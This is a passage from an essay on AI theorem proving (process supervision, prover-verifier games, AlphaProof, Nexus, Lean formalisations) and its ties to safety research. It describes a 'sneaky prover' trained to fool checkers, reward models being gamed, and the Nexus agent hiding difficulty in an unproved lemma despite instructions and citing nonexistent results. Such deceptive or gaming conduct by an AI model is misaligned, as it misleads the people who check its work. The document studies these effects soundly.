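The next major paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), was much closer to ordinary model training. It compared two ways of training reward models, which score the output of another model. Outcome supervision trains a reward model only on whether each solution's final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on whether each step is right. Outcome supervision is easy to automate, because a program can check the answers in MATH, the dataset of competition-style problems used in the paper. But it rewards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

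Step labels had to come from people. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line, and labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were ambiguous, or correct but made no progress. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the labels on each wrong solution showed how far the reasoning was sound and where it first failed. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because that might have biased them towards one method. Before starting, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 per cent of 30 test questions.

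Labelling is expensive, and labelling solutions with obvious mistakes does little to improve a reward model. Lightman and colleagues therefore chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, since the model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. They retrained the model on the new labels and repeated the process over ten rounds. The dataset, PRM800K, held about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

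To score a new solution, the reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The score is the product of the estimates for each step, so ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and lowering one of them to 0.10 reduces the score to 0.08. GPT-f also multiplied its estimates for subgoals, but a kernel checked every step of its proofs, while here the estimates were the only check on the reasoning.

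In the main test, a fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the reward model picked the one it rated highest. With process supervision, the chosen solution had the right answer on 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out MATH problems. Outcome supervision did only slightly better than choosing the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen in training, process supervision scored 72.9 per cent, outcome supervision 63.8 and choosing the most common answer 61.3.

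This comparison was not entirely fair because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small reward models with both methods on the same solutions, using the large process-supervised model instead of humans to label them. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. An earlier study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, including Irving, had found little difference between the two methods on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attributed that result to the study's much smaller number of step labels.

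OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a new state of the art in mathematical problem solving and "an important alignment benefit". OpenAI argued that process supervision rewards a model for reasoning in a way people endorse, so the reasoning should be easier to interpret, while outcome supervision might reward a bad process that produces good answers. Lightman and colleagues described the worst case, in which a model learns to exploit the gap between the measured outcome and what people want.

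Lightman and colleagues chose to train only the reward model, not the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiments didn't test whether rewarding a model for each step makes its reasoning more honest or easier to follow. Their evidence supported the narrower claim that a reward model judges mathematical solutions better when it is trained on labels for each step than on labels for the final answer alone.

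One objection is that this was capability research with an alignment argument attached. The headline result was a higher score on a mathematics benchmark, and a better reward model is useful to any lab that wants stronger reasoning. Lightman and colleagues treated the higher performance as an advantage. Safety methods often make systems less capable, an effect known as an alignment tax, and a lab under pressure to release the most capable model may refuse to use them. Process supervision had a "negative alignment tax" because it improved performance, so labs would have a commercial reason to adopt it. Lightman and colleagues cautioned that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

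The argument holds if process supervision is safer, but there was no direct evidence that it was. Later researchers adopted it largely for its performance, as the title of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) suggests. Some also found a weakness. A process-supervised reward model is a neural network trained on imperfect labels, and *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a model trained directly against it can learn to exploit its mistakes without reasoning any better. Process supervision therefore moves the problem of a gameable reward from the final answer to the individual steps.

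The paper doesn't name the team behind it, and its author list doesn't settle the question. Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment work, but Hunter Lightman's biography on OpenAI's page for his talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023) describes his focus as improving reasoning and reliability. Daniel Selsam, who had proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, helped build the mathematical training data. On the four markers, the paper's stated aim was partly safety, but it measured success by the share of problems solved. It is closer to capability research than OpenAI's other work on checking informal reasoning.

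### Solutions that a weak checker can follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied how well people could follow a model's solutions. They trained a model on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible late in training.

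They then gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. The contractors could reliably judge solutions the model wrote before this training. On solutions it wrote afterwards, they took longer and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model itself often got wrong, where a checker is most useful.

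Kirchner and colleagues wanted to keep the solutions legible, meaning easy for a person or another trusted system to check. They adapted a game from earlier work by Cem Anil and colleagues. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has two phases:

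1. The researchers train the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning. An instruction tells it to be either helpful, in which case it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, or sneaky, in which case it earns a reward for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

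Solutions containing the tricks that worked in one round become training data for the next verifier, so the prover has to find new tricks. Both models restart from their initial state each round, and only the growing collection of solutions carries over.

The aim is a relaxed version of two properties of interactive proofs. Completeness means the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means no prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted. Kirchner and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the game, both properties hold exactly when the players reach a certain equilibrium. Neural networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so in practice the researchers looked for a verifier that became harder to fool.

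In one of OpenAI's examples, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The father is therefore 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9, then claimed that five times nine was 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it calculated Shawna's age as three times five instead of three times three, and so got 75 for her father's age. A hurried reader is more likely to miss the second mistake because it is in turning the words into an equation, and every calculation after it is right.

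The verifiers became harder to fool. After the first round, none of the attacks Kirchner and colleagues tried on a verifier a hundredth the prover's size succeeded within the limit of 8,000 training steps. A verifier one ten-thousandth the prover's size made training unstable, perhaps because it was too weak to judge the solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

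No person took part in the training, but it also affected how well people could judge the solutions. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they did about as well as they had with the original model's. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warned that these figures came from a pilot study with design flaws. If the effect is real, the game produces a model that is better at fooling people, which was part of what worried Irving and colleagues in 2018. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using such a model to train AI critics to find subtle errors.

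The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model rewarded for correctness alone, a gap Kirchner and colleagues called a legibility tax. They suspected that their design made the gap larger than necessary, because the model used the same text to work out the problem and to explain it to the reader. They proposed letting one model solve the problem and training another to turn the working into something readable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that a similar split, between a solver and a translator, avoided the tax.

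They also had a safety reason for the split, warning that training a model's private reasoning to look good might teach it to hide its intentions. This warning is in tension with OpenAI's announcement a year earlier, which counted directly rewarding the chain of reasoning as an alignment advantage.

The method also needed a known correct answer for every training problem, which is easy to get for grade-school mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues could only hope that habits of clear explanation would carry over to questions that nobody can answer, where supervision would matter most, because they couldn't test this with their single dataset.

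This was the work of a safety team. A footnote credits the "Superalignment Games team", part of a group that OpenAI set up in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes the company's warning at the time that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction. OpenAI promised the group 20 per cent of its computing power but never kept that promise, according to Fortune (2024).

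Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike said on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded their group and said that other research efforts would absorb its work, Quartz reported. By the time the prover-verifier paper came out two months later, Leike and two of his co-authors had left the company. In August, Fortune (2024) reported a wider wave of departures that included Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the paper's two lead authors; Uesato; and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, an author of the process supervision paper.

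### The fallible judge

Irving and colleagues made the same comparison with Go as OpenAI's theorem-proving researchers. They wrote that AlphaZero could be seen as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. GPT-f's proof kernel provided such rules.

The safety researchers wanted to know what to do when no such rules exist. In his interview, Irving gave the example of hiring. Studies had found that employers called back fewer applicants with Black-sounding names than applicants with white-sounding names, even when their résumés were otherwise identical. A second AI system might warn the person reading a résumé to ignore the name and look at the applicant's experience. A kernel can't check whether someone is a good hire because there is no specification of one, so the person's judgment has to improve. The researchers were therefore studying people's bias, limited time and limited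 understanding, which don't affect whether a proof is valid when a kernel checks it.

The loss of legibility was a safety finding because people have no independent way to check a solution in ordinary English if they can't follow it. A prover rewarded only by a kernel, by contrast, can write proofs that are valid even if no person can follow them. That is why OpenAI could attach Lean proofs to mathematical results in 2026 without first making the arguments readable.

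The distinction isn't sharp, because people still have to judge whether a formal statement states the intended problem, as the errors in miniF2F showed. Debate or legibility training could in principle help with that judgment, but OpenAI's safety papers didn't try it. They also didn't use formal proofs as a source of reliable labels, although Kirchner and colleagues named the need for known answers as a main limitation. A proof assistant's kernel could have supplied labels for problems that people had formalized. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a similar approach in recent work by Kamoi and colleagues, which trains step-by-step checkers with formal verification tools in place of human labellers.

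## Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus

In July 2024, the same month OpenAI's researchers published their prover-verifier games, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof. It writes proofs in Lean and trains on the ones that Lean's proof kernel accepts, so it doesn't depend on a fallible judge. With a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard on that summer's IMO problems, the first medal-level score by an AI system. In May 2026, DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus, which settled questions that had been open for decades.

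### Proving as a game played in Lean

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero, the game-playing system from David Silver's group at DeepMind. The board position becomes the list of goals left to prove in Lean, and a move is a tactic. Lean computes the next position after each move, and the system wins when no goals remain. OpenAI and Meta had used the same analogy, and Meta had already borrowed AlphaZero's search, but DeepMind had far more training material and computing power.

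The system's neural network has 3 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest version of GPT-f. It reads the current goals as text, suggests tactics, and estimates how promising the position is. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give the details of its training, which had three stages:

1. The network learned to predict text from a collection of 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words.
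2. It learned to imitate people, using 300,000 examples from Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics that Lean's users maintain. Each example pairs a set of open goals with the tactic that a person chose.
3. It learned by reinforcement from its own proofs. The store of recent experience held 60 million pairs of goals and tactics, 200 times the human collection, though human examples still made up a tenth of the training material.

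At each position, the search samples six tactics from the network, and it samples more at positions it keeps returning to. *AlphaProof Paper* (domrigby, 2025), citing a post by team member Julian Schrittwieser, notes that Meta's system scored a tactic by multiplying the estimates for its subgoals, while AlphaProof uses only the estimate for the hardest subgoal. If a tactic leaves ten subgoals, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, multiplying gives 0.35, while AlphaProof's rule gives 0.9. AlphaProof's rule therefore doesn't penalize breaking a problem into many easy pieces.

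One of the shortest published proofs shows how the network and Lean's conventional software divide the work. A problem from the 2020 IMO takes four positive numbers *a* ≥ *b* ≥ *c* ≥ *d* that add up to 1 and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

AlphaProof first applies a library theorem, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, to show that the product of powers is at most a² + b² + c² + d². It then passes this bound and four identities about cubes to Lean's nonlinear arithmetic tactic, which finishes the proof. The network chose the theorem and the identities, much as GPT-f had chosen three facts for an easier inequality. Most of the other published proofs are much longer and close to unreadable, because training did not reward clarity.

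### Eighty million imperfect statements

People had written too few problems in Lean for AlphaProof to practise on, so the team fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate problems from English. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, described a collection of 1 million problems. The translator produced about 80 million formal statements from these by translating each problem many times in different ways.

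Many of the translations were wrong. According to a third-party summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the translator succeeded on its first attempt for 60 per cent of a set of representative competition problems. If that rate held for the whole collection, about 32 million statements would have differed in meaning from the original problems.

This did surprisingly little harm. Suppose the English problem asks for a proof that *n* − 1 is smaller than *n* for every positive whole number *n*, and the translator leaves out the word "positive". In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, and the translated statement fails when *n* is 0. The prover can then prove the opposite:

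```lean
theorem mistranslated : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, n - 1 < n :=
  fun h => absurd (h 0) (by decide)
```

The proof assumes the claim, applies it to 0 and derives a contradiction. It doesn't solve the original problem, but it is a correct proof of a precise statement, and a prover that trains on it learns something true about Lean's numbers. AlphaProof's settings reserved half of its attempts for disproofs, and DeepMind's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard*, describes training on proving "or disproving" millions of problems. A translation that is too easy or subtly different from the original is equally harmless, since the kernel checks each proof against the Lean statement, not the English. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo* explains that the team just needed a lot of problems stated in Lean.

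Bad translations can still waste computing time. A component called the matchmaker limited the waste by choosing which statement to attempt next. It gave full weight to statements it classed as interesting, a tenth of that to undecided ones, a thousandth to those already fully proved, and none to those already disproved. The first attempt at each statement was a search of 250 simulated steps, and each failure raised that allowance by 17 per cent, up to a limit of 16,000 steps after 27 failures.

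Training a prover this way avoids the specification problem that safety researchers most need to solve. Any well-formed statement will do for making the prover stronger, so a lab has little reason to spend money checking what each one means. Someone who wants a proof that a particular program is safe, however, needs the formal statement of that claim to be right.

### Learning during the contest

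For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem, a method Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates up to millions of variations of the problem, tries to prove or disprove them, and trains on its successes. OpenAI's statement curriculum supplied problems of mixed difficulty for general practice, while AlphaProof's variations are all close to one target problem, and what the network learns from them is used only for that problem.

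Hubert and colleagues tested the system on past IMO problems with different amounts of computing time, measured in days, hours or minutes of work by one of Google's TPU chips.

| Computing budget per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time learning | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
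| 500 TPU-days, with test-time learning | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The largest budget, 360,000 times the smallest, nearly doubled the share of number theory problems solved but added only nine percentage points in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The table can't show how much of the gain came from learning on variants and how much from extra computing time, because the two rise together. At the price DeepMind later quoted for AlphaProof's chips, 500 TPU-days per problem would cost roughly $26,000, if the chips were comparable.

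### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO sets six problems worth seven points each. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that combines a language model with a symbolic geometry engine, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions by the contest's rules.

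AlphaProof worked under different conditions from the contestants. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. People also translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a mistranslation that is harmless in training would have invalidated the answer here.

One problem showed how hard that translation can be. A snail named Turbo must cross a grid in which most rows hide a monster, and contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. People easily understand what a strategy for the snail is, but stating the problem in Lean requires defining an attempt, the knowledge gained from past attempts, and a strategy as a function from that knowledge to the next attempt. Lemmata reports that the team apparently took over a day to express the problem, and AlphaProof then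 made no progress on it.

Problems that ask for an answer posed another difficulty, since Lean can only check a statement that already contains one. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the general model of the time, therefore proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each. Lemmata suggested that the right answer to the snail problem might have been missing from the list. But in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, an online thread that Wieser (2025) opened about the Nature article, a reader quoted a passage showing that Gemini had guessed the correct answer to every problem that needed one. AlphaProof therefore failed on the snail problem because it did not find the proof.

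It's less clear how much insight the successes required. Lemmata read the proofs and judged that the proof of the hardest problem was "a complete grind", a long sequence of cases that established nothing general about the function. The other medium-difficulty success depended on a single trick, and a general model from OpenAI could produce an informal proof when given that trick as a hint. This is one reader's assessment, but it fits the gap between algebra and combinatorics in the test results.

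Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the silver-medal score took several days of computation. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they also note limitations on other kinds of difficult problems. Before their article appeared in November 2025, DeepMind had attempted the next Olympiad with a general Gemini model and no Lean checker.

### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

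*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) applied AlphaProof Nexus to unsolved problems rather than contest problems, which have known solutions. The system starts from a Lean file containing a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. Markers in the file show which parts the system may change. It can add lemmas and proof steps, and sometimes fill in a missing value, but a validator rejects the result if the system has tampered with the theorem.

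The researchers built four versions, which they called agents, meaning systems in which a language model works through many steps and uses tools.

- Agent A, the basic version, runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro independently. Each copy edits the proof, asks Lean to check it, reads the error message and tries again. If `sorry` remains at the end of an episode, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next episode starts from there.
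- Agent B can also send individual goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure.
- Agent C has no AlphaProof, but its copies share a database of partial proofs. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares these for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the comparisons produce ratings like those of chess players. Later episodes tend to start from highly rated attempts.
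- Agent D, the full version, has both AlphaProof and the shared database.

Agent C's ratings give evolutionary search a way to compare failed proof attempts, because Lean shows only that each one is not a proof.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on 353 open problems from the collection of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, stopping after 3,000 episodes if it had found no proof. It solved nine. Two of these date from 1970 and concern infinite sets of whole numbers in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones. Another concerns the set of sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. The agent proved that the share of whole numbers up to N that belong to this set does not stay above any fixed positive level as N grows. Two of the nine are variants of the listed problems, and Erdős did not pose one of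 those variants himself.

The second test used the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue in which mathematicians record number sequences and conjectures about them. Gemini translated 492 open conjectures into Lean. To catch mistranslations, the researchers required the agent first to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the published sequence. The agent then found 44 proofs that passed manual review. *Advancing Mathematics Research* also reports results from live projects, including a proof of a conjecture in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years. In optimization, the agent found a better schedule for a known algorithm and proved that it works.

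The nine successes cost a few hundred dollars each. Runs took hours or days, according to Aarhus University, whose mathematician Gergely Bérczi was the first to use Nexus in research. The price per success excludes the 344 Erdős problems on which the agent failed, and finding out which problems were tractable was itself a large expense. It also excludes about $60 per problem for AlphaProof's own computation. The OEIS conjectures were cheaper, at about $10 for each one resolved, according to a private estimate by the Nexus researchers reported in *OEIS Open* (2026).

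After the main run, the team gave the same nine Erdős problems to the simpler agents, and the basic agent solved all nine. The full version, agent D, was two to five times cheaper than the simpler agents on the two problems where it did best, but about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. AlphaProof's own tree search, without a language model directing it, solved none of the nine, and neither did the basic agent when it ran on smaller Gemini models. The nine were chosen because agent D had solved them, so the comparison doesn't show which other problems a different agent would have solved. The researchers had picked the full version because simpler loops did poorly on contest problems when they planned the run. They now expect its remaining advantage to shrink.

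*OEIS Open* supports that expectation. On the same 492 conjectures, with a limit of $50 each, the general models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 30, 26 and 22 per cent, against 9 per cent for Nexus. The comparison is rough because the models were newer than the one inside Nexus, their totals include disproofs, and the public repository for Nexus contains only 38 of its 44 OEIS proofs. But none of these models was built for theorem proving, so within two years of AlphaProof's silver medal a lab could get a strong prover largely by improving its general model and connecting it to Lean. Safety researchers who want provers may not need a lab to fund a dedicated theorem-proving effort, but they would depend on the labs' general capability research.

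### What a checked theorem guarantees

Hubert and colleagues write that recent AI systems typically lack the formal verification needed to "guarantee correctness". Verification in Lean guarantees that a proof of the formal statement is correct, as long as Lean's kernel is sound.

The failures of Nexus are the best evidence that the guarantee has practical value. When the researchers examined the most highly rated unsuccessful attempts, they found that the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one helper lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words and ended in `sorry`. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. In other attempts, it justified a missing step by citing an established result from the literature that turned out not to exist. A hurried referee could miss either kind of gap in an English proof, but in Lean the missing step is visibly unproved.

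But in three cases from the same work, the statement the agent proved was not the intended one. The formal versions of two of the Erdős questions used natural density, the share of whole numbers in a set as one counts ever higher. Some sets have no natural density because this share never settles, so the choice of definition changes the question. People changed one statement to lower density and the other to upper density only after the agent had proved both as written, and the agent solved the corrected versions too. The third case came from the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems. The agent proved a result about real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The researchers found a likely counterexample to the intended version by numerical search, and the agent proved that it worked.

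In each case an expert could say what the question was supposed to mean, and in Green's case the team could ask him. The mistakes wasted some computing time and caused a little embarrassment. Specifications for deployed AI would be larger and vaguer, and people might discover a mistake only after relying on the proof.

A safety guarantee in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense would also require a world model and a proof about the AI system whose behaviour worries people. AlphaProof's theorems are about numbers and functions, so they involve no claim about the physical world that could turn out to be false. Nobody has proved anything about AlphaProof's own network, and nobody needed to, because the kernel checks each output separately. That arrangement is safe for a system whose only output is a proof, but it gives no assurance about what the same network, or the much more general Gemini models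 in Nexus, would do with other tools or in another job.

### Kohli's earlier work on verified neural networks

Some of DeepMind's earlier research tried to prove things about neural networks themselves. In 2018 and 2019 Pushmeet Kohli, later a senior author of both AlphaProof papers, led a group there working on robust and verified AI. Image classifiers can change their answer after an alteration too small for a person to notice, so the group wanted networks that provably met a specification, such as keeping the same label when every pixel changes by less than a set amount. *Towards Robust and Verified AI* (2019), a post by Kohli, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal, describes three lines of work: searching for inputs that break a specification, training networks to satisfy it, and proving that they do.

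A method that the group developed in 2018, interval bound propagation, shows how different these proofs are from AlphaProof's. It replaces each input number with a range and calculates what range could come out of each layer of the network. For a layer that multiplies its input by weights *W* and adds *b*, a range with midpoint μ and half-width *r* becomes one with

midpoint Wμ + b and half-width |W|r

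where |W| means the weights with their minus signs removed. Take a single unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with inputs within 0.1 of 1 and 0. The output has midpoint 3 and half-width 0.5, so it must lie between 2.5 and 3.5. If, after the last layer, the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change to the image can alter the answer. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the test can fail on a network that is in fact robust. The researchers therefore trained networks to keep the ranges narrow.

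On all four markers, this work was closer to safety research than anything in the theorem-proving effort. It aimed to stop AI systems from failing, the proofs were about the AI systems themselves, and the researchers measured the share of inputs on which they could rule out an error. It also fits the definition of guaranteed safe AI fairly well, since it had a specification, a verifier, and a very small world model made up of the permitted changes to an image. But few properties people care about are as easy to write down as a limit on pixel changes.

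AlphaProof didn't use these methods. Interval bound propagation involves no proof assistant or proof search, and AlphaProof has no component that bounds a network's outputs. AlphaProof's closest predecessors are AlphaZero and the language-model provers that followed GPT-f. DeepMind also had its own earlier work on theorem proving to draw on. Eser Aygün, whom it thanked in 2024 as a past contributor, had led a 2020 DeepMind paper on learning to prove theorems from synthetic examples.

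Kohli is the only principal author from the robust and verified AI papers who is also among the AlphaProof article's 39 authors. Uesato later worked on mathematical reasoning too, but his research was on checking informal solutions, first at DeepMind with Irving and then at OpenAI. Kohli may have brought to AlphaProof an interest in specifications and in guarantees that a computer can check, but this is hard to document from author lists.

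### Who ran AlphaProof, and why

DeepMind credits Hubert, Rishi Mehta and Laurent Sartran with leading AlphaProof's development, and Silver and Kohli with advising it. Silver and Kohli also managed the combined Olympiad project with Quoc Le, a neural network researcher at Google, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. The Nature article lists Kohli and Silver last, where senior authors usually appear in this field, and names Kohli as one of three contacts.

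Silver and Kohli came to AlphaProof from different research programmes. Silver specialises in reinforcement learning and had earlier led AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional Go player. In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton used AlphaProof to argue that AI systems will outgrow human data by learning from their own attempts. The abstract of the AlphaProof article ends with the same point, that learning "from grounded experience" produces complex mathematical reasoning. Kohli ran DeepMind's research on AI for science, and DeepMind published the 2024 announcement under that heading.

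Nexus has 20 authors, half as many as AlphaProof, and seven of them had also worked on AlphaProof. Kohli is listed second to last, and Silver isn't listed. The last author is Swarat Chaudhuri, an academic expert on program synthesis who, with Yang and colleagues, co-wrote the 2024 case for formal mathematics as a new frontier in AI. Neither group was a safety team, although DeepMind had one. Theorem proving and safety weren't completely separate, because Samuel Albanie, who worked on AlphaProof, also co-wrote a 2024 paper with DeepMind's safety researchers on weak judges supervising stronger models.

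The projects' stated aims, like their teams, suggest capability research. The 2024 announcement opens with the prospect that artificial general intelligence with advanced mathematical reasoning could "unlock new frontiers in science and technology", and closes by looking forward to Gemini becoming more capable at mathematics and broader reasoning. Tsoukalas and colleagues present Nexus as a partner for mathematicians. They start from the subtle errors in proofs that language models write in English, but treat this weakness as an obstacle to using the models in research. Their remedy makes the models more useful, and they never connect it to controlling an untrusted system.

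The proofs concern contest problems and open questions in pure and applied mathematics. DeepMind measured success in Olympiad points, the share of a benchmark solved, the number of conjectures resolved and the cost of each. It reported one other kind of result, that Nexus exposed misstated problems, but treated this as a useful by-product and gave no count.

All four markers therefore place AlphaProof and Nexus in capability research, more clearly than they place OpenAI's process supervision there. Kohli had spent two years on guarantees for neural networks before he took responsibility for AlphaProof. At DeepMind, at least, ignorance of the safety uses of proof is therefore a poor explanation for the separation between theorem proving and safety research. A better explanation may be that theorem proving and neural network verification had little in common technically in 2019. AlphaProof's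 method for solving Olympiad problems and the interval bounds used to verify image classifiers could not have replaced each other. Proofs about software could serve both capability and safety research, and DeepMind turned to software in 2026 with AlphaProof Code.

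## Formal proofs from general models at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver medal, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores on the IMO problems with general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, without Lean. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing Lean proofs because their general models had begun to produce more mathematics than people could check by reading.

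### The Olympiad in prose

Three former IMO medallists awarded OpenAI's model 35 of 42 points. On the sixth problem, the model reported that it had no solution and didn't make up a plausible one. *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025) opened the Lean community's discussion of the score. Sequoia Capital reports that the core team had only three researchers and that their final push took two months, although they relied on OpenAI's existing work on training and on running models at scale.

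The result weakened the case for a separate theorem-proving team at a lab that wanted better reasoning. AlphaProof had needed people to translate the contest problems into Lean and a network trained on Lean. OpenAI's method needed neither, and any improvement in the model's reasoning carried over to other subjects. The comparison makes the general models look slightly better than it should, since they had an extra year of progress and people had to mark their solutions.

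General models were also learning to write Lean, which weakened one possible reason for having a dedicated team. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software verification company Galois, describes a researcher's surprise that Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps without help. It still needed him as a "project manager".

### Why the labs returned to Lean

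Research mathematics is much harder to mark than six Olympiad solutions, which three medallists can mark. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished, research-level problems. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) conceded that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

The company first believed that at least five of its proofs were probably correct, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then raised the number to six. The Sociable reported that mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. The organisers had also tested publicly available models, which produced confident proofs of all ten statements, but only two were correct.

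A Lean proof shifts most of this checking from experts to the model and the kernel. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a Lean proof the model had written. People still had to read the nearly 250-page accompanying paper to find out where the ideas came from. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent literature without properly citing them. OpenAI's first press release had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade, a claim the kernel can't check.

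### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community effort in 2024 to formalize a proof in Lean, and people expected the work to take years. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its general model, Claude, had formalized a proof in 11 days.

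The proof works by contradiction. From a counterexample to the theorem, one can construct a particular elliptic curve, a curve given by a cubic equation. Wiles's method shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then shows that the form lies in a space that contains no such forms, so the counterexample cannot exist. Mathlib lacked much of the theory that these steps require, so Claude had to build it.

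Anthropic's first attempts failed. Agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), from a research lab at Columbia University. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform designed by Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and leads a research group at Columbia, with his collaborators. It divides a large proof into "cards", each holding one theorem statement and, eventually, its proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how dozens of Claude agents worked on them in parallel:

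1. An agent posts a statement as a card in a shared graph, which records which theorems depend on which.
2. Other agents usually check that the statement is true as written before anyone tries to prove it.
3. If a card is too hard to prove directly, an agent posts smaller statements that would be enough and proves the card on the assumption that they hold.
4. Other agents use the graph to choose their next card, and search the plain-language descriptions for theorems they can reuse.
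5. When no open statements remain beneath a theorem, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

A toy example shows how an agent can finish a proof before the results it relies on are ready:

```lean
-- child card: the statement is posted, the proof is still missing
theorem child (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n := sorry

-- parent card: a finished proof that relies on the child's statement
theorem parent (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n + 1 :=
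  Nat.le_succ_of_le (child n)
```

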